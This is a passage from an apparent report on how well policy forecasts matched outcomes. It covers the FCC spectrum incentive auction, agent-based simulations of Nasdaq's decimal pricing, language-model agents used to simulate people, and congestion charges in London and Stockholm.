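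The forward auction used an ascending clock format. The FCC named a price for a generic 10 MHz block in each of 416 areas, carriers said how many blocks they wanted, and the FCC raised the price wherever demand exceeded supply. A carrier could reduce its demand in an area only if total demand in that area still covered the supply. Once the quantities were settled, the winners bid again for specific frequencies.

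This format was faster than the 1994 format, but it may have produced worse results. *A Computational and Experimental Examination of the FCC Incentive Auction* compares the two using automated bidders and human volunteers. The newer format took fewer rounds in the simulations, but efficiency and revenue were consistently lower with both kinds of bidder.

The auction could end only when carriers' bids covered the payments to broadcasters and the cost of moving stations and running the auction. The FCC also required the average price in the 40 largest areas to be at least $1.25 per MHz-pop (one megahertz of spectrum covering one person).

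### What forecasters expected

The FCC's *Incentive Auction Task Force Releases Initial Clearing Target Optimization Simulations* (2015) reports how much spectrum the agency could try to clear under different assumptions about the share of stations taking part. The result was 84 MHz with 40–50% of stations, 114 MHz with 50–60%, and 126 MHz with 60–70%. The simulations covered interference between stations and did not estimate what anyone would pay.

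Critics thought the FCC staff's spectrum-clearing simulations were too optimistic. According to Next TV's *FCC Releases Data on Spectrum-Clearing Simulations*, Commissioner Ajit Pai called the results misleading because staff had left out interference from Mexican stations. ATBA (2015), a group that included owners of low-power stations, made the same objection and argued that the FCC should aim to clear no more than 84 MHz. NAB (2015), the broadcasters' association, complained that staff had released partial results from only two simulations per clearing target.

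*Design of the Reverse Auction in the Broadcast Incentive Auction* (Cramton, Lopez and colleagues, 2015) gave a much fuller forecast. A member of a coalition of broadcasters hoping to sell had paid for the work, although the researchers said they had a free hand. They estimated each station's value to its owner from revenue data, past sales and conversations with broadcasters. They then simulated 180 complete reverse auctions, each of which needed about 800,000 checks on whether a station would fit. To test the results' sensitivity, they raised all station values by 50%, 100%, 150% and 200%, and tried several pricing rules.

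With the original values, clearing 126 MHz cost about $35 billion. To attract more sellers, the researchers recommended raising the starting clock to $1,500 and giving less weight to a station's audience size in the formula. They also wanted the FCC to drop a proposed rule that would have kept cutting prices after competition had ended. These changes suited the coalition's members, but the simulations also supported a public reason for them, since more sellers would free more spectrum.

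They did not simulate the forward auction at all. Instead they took the average price for paired spectrum in the previous big sale, known as AWS-3, which had ended in January 2015. That price was $2.72 per MHz-pop. The 126 MHz target would yield ten blocks of 10 MHz, and the coverage area had about 312 million people, so

2.72 × 100 MHz × 312 million people ≈ $84.9 billion

They thought the true figure would probably be higher, because lower frequencies reach further and pass through walls better. On these numbers, the carriers would pay $50 billion more than the broadcasters required, and the auction would finish in one stage. "Given the AWS-3 results, this is a safe expectation," they wrote.

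The Technology Policy Institute's *Don't Be Disappointed by the FCC's Incentive Auction*, which its president, Scott Wallsten, wrote during the auction's final stage, cites earlier estimates of $70–80 billion. One article had described JP Morgan's forecast as "only" $25–35 billion. In April 2015, the Congressional Budget Office forecast that the government would net $10–40 billion after paying broadcasters.

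### What happened

Enough broadcasters signed up for the FCC to start with a clearing target of 126 MHz, as it announced in *Initial Clearing Target of 126 Megahertz Set* (2016). But in the first stage, broadcasters' total asking price exceeded the bids for the spectrum by $63 billion, and the FCC had to reduce the target three times to close the gap.

| Stage | Clearing target | Blocks for carriers | Cost of buying out broadcasters | Carriers' bids |
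|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126 MHz | 10 | $86.4 billion | $23.1 billion |
| 2 | 114 MHz | 9 | $54.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| 3 | 108 MHz | 8 | $40.3 billion | $19.7 billion |
| 4 | 84 MHz | 7 | $10.1 billion | $19.6 billion |

Bids for specific frequencies brought the final total to $19.8 billion. Discounts for small bidders reduced this to $19.3 billion, and about $7 billion remained after payments to broadcasters and roughly $2 billion of other costs.

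Moving from seven blocks to eight would have cost another $30 billion, more than the carriers bid for all seven. One reason is that the first seven formed one continuous band, while clearing an eighth meant skipping over channel 37, which is reserved for radio astronomy, and freeing 24 MHz to gain 10.

Cramton and colleagues expected AT&T and Verizon to win the seven blocks open to all bidders in most markets, while T-Mobile and Sprint competed for three blocks reserved for smaller companies. But Sprint did not take part, and Verizon qualified but never bid. AT&T had the largest commitment early on, peaking at $7.4 billion, then tried to drop out entirely. T-Mobile spent the most, $8.0 billion, followed by the satellite television company Dish with $6.2 billion and Comcast with $1.7 billion.

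Ausubel and colleagues suggest that AT&T changed its plans because it was negotiating to buy Time Warner, or because it expected to win a government contract that came with other spectrum. No auction model could have predicted either reason, but a forecaster could have included a scenario in which one or two of the big carriers stayed away.

### Which forecasts were right

The table compares the main forecasts with the nearest thing that anyone could measure.

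| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC: initial target if 60–70% of stations took part | 126 MHz | 126 MHz | 1.0 |
| Cramton and colleagues: cost of clearing 126 MHz | About $35 billion | $86.4 billion | 0.4 |
| Cramton and colleagues: carriers' bids for ten blocks | $84.9 billion | $23.1 billion | 3.7 |
| Higher analysts' estimates: auction revenue | $70–80 billion | $19.8 billion | 3.5–4.0 |
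| JP Morgan: auction revenue | $25–35 billion | $19.8 billion | 1.3–1.8 |
| Congressional Budget Office: net proceeds | $10–40 billion | About $7 billion | 1.4–5.7 |

The FCC's simulation assumed a level of participation that was roughly met. By Newman and colleagues' count, 64% of stations in the main television band took part, which surprised many people at the time. In Next TV's *FCC Sets 126 MHz Spectrum Auction Clearing Target*, Preston Padden, who had led the broadcasters' coalition, said 126 MHz was far above early estimates of likely participation. Omitting Mexican stations mattered less than critics feared because the U.S. and Mexican governments agreed to move nearly all of those stations below channel 37. The final target matched the 84 MHz that ATBA had preferred, but this was because of price.

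Repacking the stations also worked. The seven blocks that the FCC sold were free of interference from television. TelecomTV's *FCC announces results of world's first broadcast incentive auction* reports new channel assignments for 957 stations that had not sold. The models could do this well because most of the information they needed was in a published list of which stations interfered with which. Finding an arrangement of channels was a very hard computing problem, but it did not require knowing a company's plans.

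Theory also predicted well how bidders would respond to the rules. Carriers knew that stage one needed more than $88 billion and would fail, so many placed bids that kept their right to bid later without revealing what they wanted. Some owners of several stations may have held a few back to raise the price of the others, as PageNet had once held back demand. OTA Broadcasting, a private equity firm, owned 11 stations in the Pittsburgh market and sold five. In the final bidding for specific frequencies, each winner paid only for the value its choice took away from others. Theorists had shown that this rule could let winners pay nothing even against competing bids. Ausubel and colleagues found three such cases, apparently the first documented in practice. In one, Dish had offered $237,000 for a block that another bidder won for free.

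The designers still missed some things. The FCC had based its minimum of $1.25 partly on earlier auctions, and the average price at the end of the main bidding was $1.27. The auction passed the minimum because T-Mobile asked for a third block in Los Angeles in the second round of stage four. Ausubel and colleagues think it plausible that without that request the auction would have gone to a fifth stage and sold only six blocks. The auction also took a year, from March 2016 to March 2017, while Cramton and colleagues had expected it to finish in the second quarter of 2016 even with several stages.

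The largest forecast errors were in the prices bidders would pay. On the carriers' side, nearly all the error came from the AWS-3 price. Analysts had expected about $1.00 per MHz-pop, but the result was $2.72, a forecast-to-result ratio of 0.37. They then raised their expectations for the next auction to match, but it brought about $0.90, so a forecast based on AWS-3 was about three times too high. The Dutch government had made the same mistake by relying on the British price. Wallsten's comparison with earlier FCC auctions suggests that AWS-3 was an outlier, and a forecast based on those earlier auctions would have been much closer.

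The reduction in spectrum explains little of the forecast error. Even in stage one, with ten blocks on offer, carriers bid only $23.1 billion. They might have paid more, since nobody expected that stage to succeed, but the seven blocks they eventually bought would have cost $59 billion at AWS-3 prices.

Ausubel and colleagues tested whether the missing carriers could account for the difference. They took each bidder's highest bid for a licence in AWS-3 as its value and its largest total commitment as its budget, except for Dish, whose budget they set at $10 billion. When they reran that auction without Verizon and with AT&T dropping out partway, revenue fell from $41.3 billion to $16.5 billion. The rerun helps show how much revenue depends on two companies, but it is limited because a winning bid is only the minimum the licence was worth to the winner. Their most generous alternative gave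 $17.9 billion, still below what the incentive auction raised.

Cramton and colleagues had tested their results against much higher station values but not against lower bids from carriers, where their assumption failed most badly. The $35 billion forecast for broadcasters was also too low, by more than half, and the reason is less clear. Newman and colleagues report that payments to frozen stations had already passed $50 billion after the first round of stage one. Much of the $86 billion therefore consisted of prices close to the FCC's opening offers, in places where too few stations had signed up to compete. Cramton and colleagues had expected only a handful of stations to freeze before the bidding began. They also assumed that every station would exit at its true value, which rules out an owner holding stations back.

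### Rerunning the auction with other rules

Newman and colleagues, including Milgrom and Ilya Segal, two of the auction's designers, later used simulation to test whether different rules would have done better. For each comparison, they drew random values for every station and simulated the reverse auction with those values twice, once under the actual rules and once with one rule changed. They repeated this, usually 50 times, and compared the cost to the government and the value of the stations that went off the air.

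The researchers used two sets of station values because the results depend on them. One came from earlier research that valued a station by its cash flow or by the price of its licence and tower, whichever was higher. The other came from bids that the FCC released two years after the auction, which let the researchers calculate upper and lower limits on many stations' values. The first set implied that about 1,416 stations in the main band would take part, and the second implied 877. The actual number was 930. The overestimate from the first set is some evidence that Cramton and colleagues were not the only ones to underestimate what broadcasters thought their stations were worth.

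| Change to the rules | Average effect on cost, earlier values | Average effect on cost, values from bids |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the lower television bands | +23% | +32% |
| Reach 84 MHz after four stages instead of one | +50% | +19% |
| Stop lowering offers to stations with small audiences | +39% | −5% |

The study also found that without custom software for checking whether stations fit, the cost could have been more than 20% higher. Trying to free too many channels at first raised the cost because stations that exit in an early stage keep their places in later ones. In the example above, the FCC would have paid $70 million instead of $80 million if it had aimed to free one channel from the start. B would then have exited at $50 million, before C, and taken the second channel.

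The FCC could not have known the right target in advance, so the researchers tested a rule that required no forecast: carriers bid first, and the reverse auction stops as soon as its cost exceeds their total bids. In simulations of the main band alone, the cost under this rule was within about 1% of the cost of an auction that started at the right target. In the real first stage, the rule would have stopped the reverse auction in the first round, saving at least a month. A bad revenue forecast matters much less if the FCC can find out what carriers will pay before it buys anything.

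Comparing two runs with the same values removes some of the uncertainty about those values, so the researchers could say more about rules than Cramton and colleagues could about revenue. Under both sets of values, including the lower bands and aiming for the right target saved money, though the size of the saving varied a lot. For the rule on small-audience stations, the most politically contentious of the three, even the direction of the effect depended on which set was used. A regulator using simulations to decide on that rule would first need to know which set of values was right.

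The four-stage penalty is also less certain than the table suggests. The estimate assumes that the FCC could clear every station from the carriers' band. When the researchers let some stations stay in that band, as the real rules did, and left out the lower television bands, four stages cost only about 1% more than one. They also could not reproduce how the FCC chose its targets, because the data on interference between television and mobile services are not public.

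All the simulations assume that station owners bid truthfully and consider only the current round. This assumption is sound for an owner with a single station and no option to move to a lower band, but weak for the private equity firms that bought stations before the auction. The model of carriers' bids is based on only four observations, one total from each stage. It can therefore help compare two ways of stopping an auction, but it is little help in predicting what carriers would pay in the next one.

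## Agent-based models, from the 2001 Nasdaq rule to language-model agents

The simulations of the incentive auction assumed that station owners bid truthfully. An agent-based model lets the analyst drop that assumption and give each actor its own rule, including rules for exploiting the others. The best-known forecast of this kind concerns the American stock market's 2001 switch from fractional to decimal prices.

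### The switch to decimal prices

Before 2001, the minimum step in US share prices, called the tick size, was a sixteenth of a dollar, or 6.25 cents. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), ordered a switch to prices in dollars and cents, which cut the tick to one cent. Nasdaq dealers, known as market makers, quote one price to buy a share and a higher price to sell it. The difference, called the spread, is income for the dealer and a cost for the investor. The spread cannot be narrower than one tick, so the SEC expected smaller ticks to make trading cheaper.

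Smaller ticks also make it cheaper to get ahead of another investor's order. *Securities Markets* (2005), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, describes an investor who offers to buy 15,000 shares at $10.00. Another trader bids $10.01 for 100 shares and buys first. If the price then looks likely to drop, that trader can sell the 100 shares to the large investor at $10.00 and lose $1, compared with $6.25 under the old tick.

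### A simulated stock market, step by step

In *Tick size and spreads*, Loistl, Schossmann and Veverka (2004) simulated the change for the Nasdaq shares of Palm, Cisco, Juniper and Genzyme. The agents were a group of market makers and 40 investors with $1 billion each, half in shares and half in cash. Pessimistic investors thought a share was worth slightly less than its opening price on average, and optimists thought it was worth 1% to 5% more, depending on whether the simulated market was falling, volatile or rising.

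Under the model's rules, a market maker who attracts fewer orders than average narrows the spread to win more, and one who earns less than average widens it. Investors are more likely to take an action the more they expect to gain from it, so chance affects every run. The simulated market uses procedures copied from Nasdaq. For example, orders of up to 1,000 shares go through immediately at the best price, while larger ones wait in a market maker's order book.

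The researchers based the simulated investors' behaviour on the literature on investor psychology, then checked the model against Nasdaq's 1997 tick reduction from an eighth to a sixteenth. For shares above $10, simulated spreads fell by 13.7%, compared with 10.9% and 14.7% in two studies of real trading. But the 13.7% comes from the rising-market scenario, and the other two scenarios give averages of 7.6% and 6.6%. Share prices did rise in 1997, so the choice was reasonable, but a forecaster wouldn't know in advance which scenario to use.

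To reduce the influence of chance, they ran the model 15 times for each combination of share, scenario and tick size. With a half-dollar tick in a falling market, Juniper's average spread ranged from 5 to 56 cents across runs, so they could have learned very little from a single run. With a one-cent tick, the range was only 2.6 to 3.3 cents. These ranges measure only the effect of chance, assuming the model's rules are right.

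The researchers fitted a straight line through the results for seven tick sizes, from 50 cents down to one, and used it to estimate the effect of moving from a sixteenth of a dollar to a cent. They forecast that spreads would fall by 7.9% on average, with individual results ranging from a 15.5% fall to a 2.8% rise. They used share prices from the start of April 2001, when Nasdaq was already switching to one-cent ticks, and wrote before any results of the switch were out.

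Nasdaq's own results, published that June, showed that the average quoted spread fell by 50.8%, from 7.8 cents to 3.8, according to PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Reports Smooth Sailing with Decimal Switch* (2001). The forecast ratio is 0.16, and the outcome was far outside the published range.

Much of this error came from the straight line. In the simulated data, spreads were on average 52% lower at a one-cent tick than at a sixteenth, which almost exactly matches the actual fall. The match is partly luck, because the average combines falls of more than 90% for Juniper and Genzyme, a fall of 54% for Palm and a rise of 29% for Cisco, one of the most heavily traded shares on the market. *Trade Execution Costs and Market Quality after Decimalization* (Bessembinder, 2003) found that heavily traded shares actually had the largest declines.

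### Six predictions for Nasdaq

Nasdaq itself had commissioned a more ambitious model from BiosGroup, a consultancy whose team included Vincent Darley and Alexander Outkin. *An Agent-based Model of the Nasdaq Stock Market* (Outkin 2012) describes a market in a single share whose true value moves at random. Investors see an imprecise estimate of that value. Some compare it with the market price, and others follow price trends. Market makers learn from the orders they receive, some of them through reinforcement learning, in which a program repeats actions that have earned it money. When an agent goes bankrupt, a new strategy replaces it. The model also includes "parasites", which undercut the best quote by one tick and supply few shares.

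Nasdaq gave the team records showing which market maker was behind each trade, data that outsiders rarely get. The team first matched overall statistics, such as trade sizes and volumes, and then the behaviour of individual dealers. For some fairly simple dealer strategies, the simulated version matched the real one with a precision of 60–70%.

The project ran from about 1998 to 2001, and the team presented results at a conference in March 2000, a year before the switch. The table compares the project's six predictions with later evidence, mostly from GAO.

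| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Prices will track a share's true value less well | Nasdaq dealers displayed about two-thirds fewer shares at the best price, but hourly price swings became smaller |
| Trading volume will rise, by anything from 15% to 600% | Volume rose 1%, according to Nasdaq's report of June 2001 |
| The effect on investors' wealth may be ambiguous | Trading costs fell for small investors, and by 30–53% for large ones |
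| Market makers will change strategy abruptly | Many began charging commissions, and their number fell from almost 500 to about 260 by 2004 |
| Spreads may cluster more often at certain values | Quotes clustered at multiples of five cents, but less so over time |
| Traders who undercut others by one tick may do better | Traders and an SEC official reported more of this |

Outkin's 2019 slides, *Nasdaq Modeling and Complex Systems Prediction*, report that five of six predictions were correct. The incorrect one appears to be trading volume, since Outkin's 2012 list of confirmed predictions includes the other five. Volume was the only numerical prediction, and Nasdaq's figure fell outside its very wide range. Falling share prices in 2001 may have reduced trading.

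Several of the five successes are doubtful. The team set the share's true value in the simulation, but nobody knows a real share's true value, and Outkin calls the evidence here indirect. Bessembinder found no sign of the systematic price reversals that would follow if decimal pricing had made dealers less willing to trade. The prediction of "ambiguous" effects on wealth is compatible with almost any result, and the actual fall in trading costs was fairly clear. The team had already seen market makers change strategy abruptly in the 1997 data, and GAO also attributes the dealers' later troubles to falling share prices and electronic competitors. GAO measured clustering in prices rather than spreads, and only after the switch.

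The prediction about undercutting was right and mattered to large investors, but Lawrence Harris, a finance professor, had made it in 1997 without a simulation. He pointed out that smaller ticks make it cheaper to step in front of other people's orders. Under stricter scoring, one of the six predictions would be a clear success, one would be a miss, and four would be either too vague to be proved wrong or unsettled by the evidence. None of the six included a figure for the fall in spreads, the main benefit the SEC wanted for investors.

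Others have nevertheless cited the result. Darley and Outkin (2007) made the original comparison themselves in *Validation*, a seven-page chapter of their book on the model. *Adding to the Regulator's Toolbox* (2011) repeats the score of five out of six in its review of market models. MITRE (2023), a non-profit research organisation, cited the success of the Nasdaq simulations in a letter to the SEC as a reason to use such models in rulemaking.

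### Why many sets of rules fit the same data

Suppose dealers quote a spread of 12.5 cents when the tick is 6.25 cents. One modeller assumes that dealers always quote two ticks, and another that they need to cover costs of 12 cents a share and round up to the next tick. Both rules reproduce the data, but at a one-cent tick the first implies a spread of 2 cents and the second a spread of 12. More data from the same period would not help the modellers choose between the rules, but older data from when the tick was 12.5 cents would. At that tick, the first rule implies a 25-cent spread and the second a 12.5-cent spread. Data from before and after a past rule change can therefore be more useful for testing a model than years of data under a single rule.

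A market model can reproduce a real pattern without showing what causes it. Extreme price changes are much more common in stock markets than a bell curve would suggest, and one popular explanation is that traders copy each other. Outkin's slides show that the Nasdaq model produces these extremes without any copying. The model's spreads also cluster at certain values although its dealers never collude. In the 1990s, the SEC investigated real Nasdaq dealers after two economists noticed clustering and suspected collusion. The model cannot show whether collusion caused the real clustering, which matters because enforcement is the remedy for collusion but may not remove clustering that arises without it.

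MITRE's own experiment shows how much the results depend on the rules given to the simulated traders. MITRE simulated two fictitious $100 shares at ticks of 5, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 cents, in more than 100 trials that averaged 476,000 trades each. The average spread was about $1.14 when most traders placed nearly random bids and $0.35 when most adjusted their bids to the market. Changing the tick usually made no statistically significant difference to the spread, and the two significant differences were 2 and 3 cents. Four tick sizes and two kinds of trader give 12 comparisons, so one of these two differences could easily be due to chance.

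MITRE concluded that for the kind of shares it modelled, traders' behaviour matters far more than the tick size. But it called the results preliminary, and it had left out traders who adapt to a new tick size and shares whose spreads were already stuck at one tick, which were the ones the SEC wanted to change.

### A randomised test: the tick size pilot

By 2012 some people in the industry blamed one-cent ticks for the dwindling number of small companies on the stock market, arguing that dealers earned too little to bother trading their shares. Congress told the SEC to study the matter, and according to the Mercatus Center, the SEC approved a pilot in May 2015. Starting in October 2016, the pilot raised the tick to five cents for the shares of about 1,200 randomly chosen smaller companies and left others at one cent for comparison.

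The pilot had a control group, a great advantage over 2001, when Nasdaq switched all its shares within weeks in a falling market. Anything that affected the whole market during the pilot affected both groups. Rosenblatt Securities' *Tick Pilot Assessment*, which the exchanges commissioned, could compare the two groups' order books from April 2016, before the change, to the end of 2017.

Shares with a two-cent spread now needed a spread of at least five cents, so dealers could earn more on each trade. According to *Subsidizing Liquidity with Wider Ticks*, market makers' daily profits in the five-cent shares rose by about 40%. If profits had grown in proportion to the tick, they would have risen by 400%. The pilot also showed that the same tick does not suit every share. MITRE interprets later research, including the SEC's reanalysis of the pilot, as showing that small ticks suit shares with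 narrow spreads, while larger ticks can help those with wide spreads, partly because they discourage undercutting.

The pilot is not a substitute for a test of the 2001 forecasts, because it made ticks larger rather than smaller and computers did most of the trading by 2016. Pilots are also slow, and companies can fight them. In 2020, exchanges defeated a later SEC experiment with trading fees in an appeals court. MITRE offers simulation as an alternative that poses no risk to the market, but a simulation, unlike the pilot, does not measure an actual effect.

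### How few forecasts anyone can check

Outside the stock market, the clearest case is electricity. In 2000 John Bower and Derek Bunn of London Business School simulated a planned reform of the wholesale market in England and Wales, modelling generating companies as agents that learned from their own profits. In the simulation, paying each company its own bid, as the government proposed, produced higher prices than paying all of them the same market price. The reform took effect in March 2001, and wholesale prices were lower afterwards than in the late 1990s. However, the large generators had also sold power stations to competitors and spare capacity was plentiful, so economists disagree about how much the reform contributed to the fall.

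Transport researchers have also compared dynamic traffic simulations with the effects of Stockholm's congestion charge. But agent-based forecasts that were published before a rule took effect and later checked against the results are very rare. Perhaps three reasonably clear cases could serve as a reference class, and two of them concern the same rule. Only the Nasdaq team's forecast was rated well, and the team did the rating itself.

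### Agents that run on language models

Writing behavioural rules by hand is hard, so some researchers now use a large language model to simulate each agent. The prompt describes a person and a situation, and the model's answer becomes the agent's action. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effects on jobs, describes one such simulation with 8.4 million agents representing New York City's population. Its makers checked the agents' overall behaviour against census and labour statistics. The method appeals to regulators because they can place such agents under rules that have never existed. *Position* nevertheless describes it as most likely a complement to existing methods, useful for generating and stress-testing hypotheses.

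The largest direct comparison with real people uses "digital twins", which are language models that simulate particular individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the people and their twins new questions. The 19 preregistered studies covered 164 outcomes and 1,784 people, on topics including hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation.

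| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If the person answered 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scores 0.83. Twins given hundreds of a person's answers were barely more accurate than twins given only a few demographic facts. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers predict who will answer higher than whom, and 0.2 is about as strong as the link between height and intelligence.

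Two earlier studies had reported that twins predicted people's answers 85% and 88% as accurately as people repeated their own. Peng and colleagues note that those tests used well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language models' training data. In the second study, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects seen in people.

Most policy questions depend more on averages than on individuals, and the twins predicted averages somewhat better. Their mean answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations from the human mean, about as accurate as a survey of eight to ten people. That is impressive for a method that surveys no one, but a poor substitute for a survey of a thousand people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) found that models given only a short description of each participant reproduced several overall patterns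 in how people update their beliefs. But it concluded that researchers still need human data to estimate the size of an effect, which is what regulators usually want to know.

Simulated people also give answers that are too similar. In one large collection of social science experiments, *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) found that the standard deviation of simulated answers was typically 0.49 times that of human answers. For 28 outcomes, the model gave every simulated person the same answer. The errors are hard to correct because their direction can change unpredictably from topic to topic, as it did in research described in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026).

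Too little variety among simulated people can make a policy forecast badly wrong even when their average is right, because a rule mostly changes the behaviour of people near a threshold. Suppose the highest toll drivers would pay for a trip is normally distributed, with a mean of $20 and a standard deviation of $10. A $9 toll would then deter 13.6% of drivers. A simulation with the same mean but a standard deviation of $5 would forecast 1.4%, about a tenth of the true effect.

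### From survey answers to a new rule

Success with surveys may not carry over to forecasting the effects of a rule, because people may not do what they say and their answers may depend on how everyone else reacts. In the Nasdaq case, the important responses came from traders who found new strategies and investors who split up large orders to avoid being undercut. In the 2019 slides, Outkin lists other ways people can make a forecast wrong, such as leaving the market, lobbying the regulator or opening a rival trading venue. A language model that answers one question at a time on behalf of one person simulates none of these responses unless the modeller builds them in.

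Some projects do let language-model agents interact. *PolicySim* (2026) simulates a social network so that a platform can test interventions. It compares the agents' posts and actions with those of real users and tracks how opinions shift over time. These checks show whether the agents behave like users under existing conditions. In the spread example, the same kind of evidence could not distinguish the two dealers.

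*LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh, 2026) comes closer to testing how people respond to a rule. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to play ten residents of the United Arab Emirates during the COVID-19 pandemic. Given a date and the strictness of the restrictions, each agent reported how likely it was to go to work, shop or stay at home. The researchers used data from April 2020 to March 2021 to convert these answers into changes in mobility, then forecast mobility from October 2021. The typical error was 25.8 percentage points, 21% lower than the 32.5 points for a standard statistical model.

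However, the whole improvement comes from one of the six categories, workplaces, where the statistical model's error was 70.5 and the agents' was 7.6. Without workplaces, the agents' average error is 29.4 and the statistical model's is 24.9. The agents did better for shops and parks, and worse for groceries, public transport and time at home. The test covers only ten dates. The researchers also say they would compare their forecasts with repeating the last known value, but they report no result for that comparison.

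The conversion step also accounted for much of the accuracy. Without it the agents' error was 78.3, so the language model supplied a rough ordering of dates, while the size of the response came from past data. A government planning a first-of-its-kind rule would have no such data for the conversion.

The model's training data may also have included the outcome, since Google released it several years after the pandemic restrictions. The researchers acknowledge that this could have influenced the results. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tried to limit this problem by giving models only evidence dated before each decision. The models had to predict which of 1,260 AI policies would pass, whom they would affect and whether the effect would be good or bad. A single prompt that considered all the affected groups together scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher, on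 a scale from 0 to 1, than separate agents for each group. Letting the agents discuss and revise their answers changed scores by at most 0.02. The agent-based design therefore did not improve the scores. The answers counted as correct on who would gain or lose came from expert analyses rather than measured effects, so a high score on those questions means agreement with experts.

Dating the evidence in the prompt also doesn't change what a model learned in training. The only sure way to rule out that the model already learned the outcome is to publish its forecast before the outcome exists. Peng and colleagues did the equivalent for surveys by asking people questions that nobody had asked them before, and the correlation fell to 0.2 on those questions. None of these studies has published a forecast of a rule's effects before they occurred.

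## Congestion charges in London, Stockholm and Gothenburg, 2003 to 2013

Transport planners have put forecasts on record before a rule took effect, which the makers of language-model simulations have not done. London, Stockholm and Gothenburg each estimated how much traffic would fall before they began charging drivers, and each counted the cars afterwards. Traffic fell in all three cities, as forecast, and the size of the cut was roughly right. The forecasts were less accurate on revenue and on how much time drivers would save, although saving time is the usual reason for a charge.

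### How a city transport model forecasts a charge

Planners in both Swedish cities used the national transport model, Sampers. *Forecasting effects of congestion charges* (West, Börjesson and Engelson, 2016) describes how it works. Analysts divide the region into zones and estimate how many trips people make for each of six purposes, such as work, school and recreation. A nested logit model then splits the trips between destinations and between car, public transport, cycling and walking. Nested logit is a version of McFadden's formula that groups similar options, so a new bus line takes more passengers from other buses than from cars. The charge is added to the cost of car trips that cross the cordon, the ring of checkpoints around the charged area. In the model, a commuter may then switch to the train, and a shopper may go somewhere outside the ring or stay at home.

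The model then chooses a route for each car trip. It scores every route by

U = α × time + β × distance + charge

and sends drivers along the one with the lowest score. Here β is the cost of driving a kilometre, and α is the value of travel time, the amount a driver would pay to save an hour. If α is €10, a charge of €2 counts for as much as 12 extra minutes on the road.

Time depends on how many other drivers choose the same road, through a curve that planners call a volume-delay function. A widely used version, from the US Bureau of Public Roads, is

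time = empty-road time × [1 + 0.15 × (traffic / capacity)⁴]

On a road that takes 10 minutes when empty and carries 20% more traffic than its rated capacity, the delay is 3.1 minutes. If a fifth of the cars leave, the delay falls to 1.3 minutes. A fairly small cut in traffic can therefore remove more than half of the delay, and an error in the curve relating traffic to delay can matter more than an error in the number of cars.

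As in the toll example, shorter delays draw some drivers back, so the model recalculates the choice of destination and mode with the new travel times. It repeats this until the figures settle, usually after four rounds.

Sampers also assigns fixed shares of travel to the morning peak, the afternoon peak and the rest of the day, so travellers in the model cannot leave home earlier to pay less. It holds freight and other professional traffic constant whatever the charge. The model is static, with the delay on each road depending only on that road's traffic, so a queue cannot grow back through a junction and block the streets behind it.

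### Traffic and revenue in London

In February 2003 Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, began charging drivers £5 a day to use a central zone of 21 square kilometres on weekdays. It had expected 10–15% less traffic in the zone and 20–30% less delay. In the first year traffic fell by about 15% and delay by about 30%, both at the top of the expected range. West and colleagues cite a 2006 review by Jonathan Leape, which found that the traffic forecast was fairly accurate but slightly underestimated the reduction.

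The revenue forecast was much less accurate. TfL had expected a surplus of roughly £130 million a year after running costs, but received £68 million in the first financial year, a forecast ratio of 1.9. Two years later, after the daily charge had risen to £8, the surplus was about £120 million, still below the forecast.

Part of the explanation is that total traffic and paying traffic changed by different amounts. The number of cars entering the zone fell by about a third, while the number of taxis and buses, which paid nothing, rose by about a fifth. If 70 of every 100 vehicles were liable for the £5 charge, a 27% fall in their number and a 17% rise in exempt vehicles would reduce total traffic by 14%, which is close to what TfL counted. An analyst who applied that 14% to every kind of vehicle would expect about 60 payers and £301 in revenue. There would actually be about 51 payers and £256,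 or 15% less.

Fixed costs make the shortfall in the surplus larger. If the scheme costs £150 to run for every 100 vehicles that used to enter, the surplus drops 30%, from £151 to £106. A charge that deters more drivers than expected can therefore cut traffic by more than forecast while raising less money than forecast. Discounts and evasion also reduced London's revenue, so the larger cut in paying traffic explains only part of the gap.

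The accuracy of the traffic forecasts also depends on when they are checked. By 2007, delays in the zone had nearly returned to their level before the charge, although traffic was still lower. TfL attributed the renewed delays to roadworks and to road space it had given to buses and pedestrians. If that is right, delays would have been even worse without the charge, but nobody measured how much worse.

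### Stockholm: a forecast that its makers doubted

Stockholm introduced its charge in January 2006 as a seven-month trial, held a referendum, and made the charge permanent in August 2007. Drivers paid €1–2, depending on the time of day, each time they crossed a cordon of 18 checkpoints around the inner city, up to €6 a day. Politicians aimed to cut traffic across the cordon by 10–15%. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014), they based this target loosely on earlier proposals. After a few weeks, the reduction settled at around 22%.

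The model had predicted a larger cut than the target, but the modellers thought this unreasonable. *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (Eliasson, Börjesson and colleagues, 2013) later compared the forecast with the outcome. The table uses the figures Eliasson reports from this comparison, with the target added.

| | Predicted | Measured | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians' target for traffic across the cordon | −10 to −15% | −22% | 0.5–0.7 |
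| Model: traffic across the cordon, peak hours | −17% | −19% | 0.9 |
| Model: traffic across the cordon, all charged hours | −16% | −20% | 0.8 |
| Model: public transport passengers | +6% | +4 to 5% | 1.2–1.5 |

The model also predicted correctly that about half of the drivers who gave up crossing the cordon would switch to public transport. Planners had worried that traffic would move to the roads around the city, but the model correctly predicted that this would not be a serious problem. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues, 2012) reports that only 1% of commuters' car trips switched route to avoid the cordon. Commercial traffic, which Sampers holds constant, fell by about 15%, which may partly explain why the predicted cut was too small.

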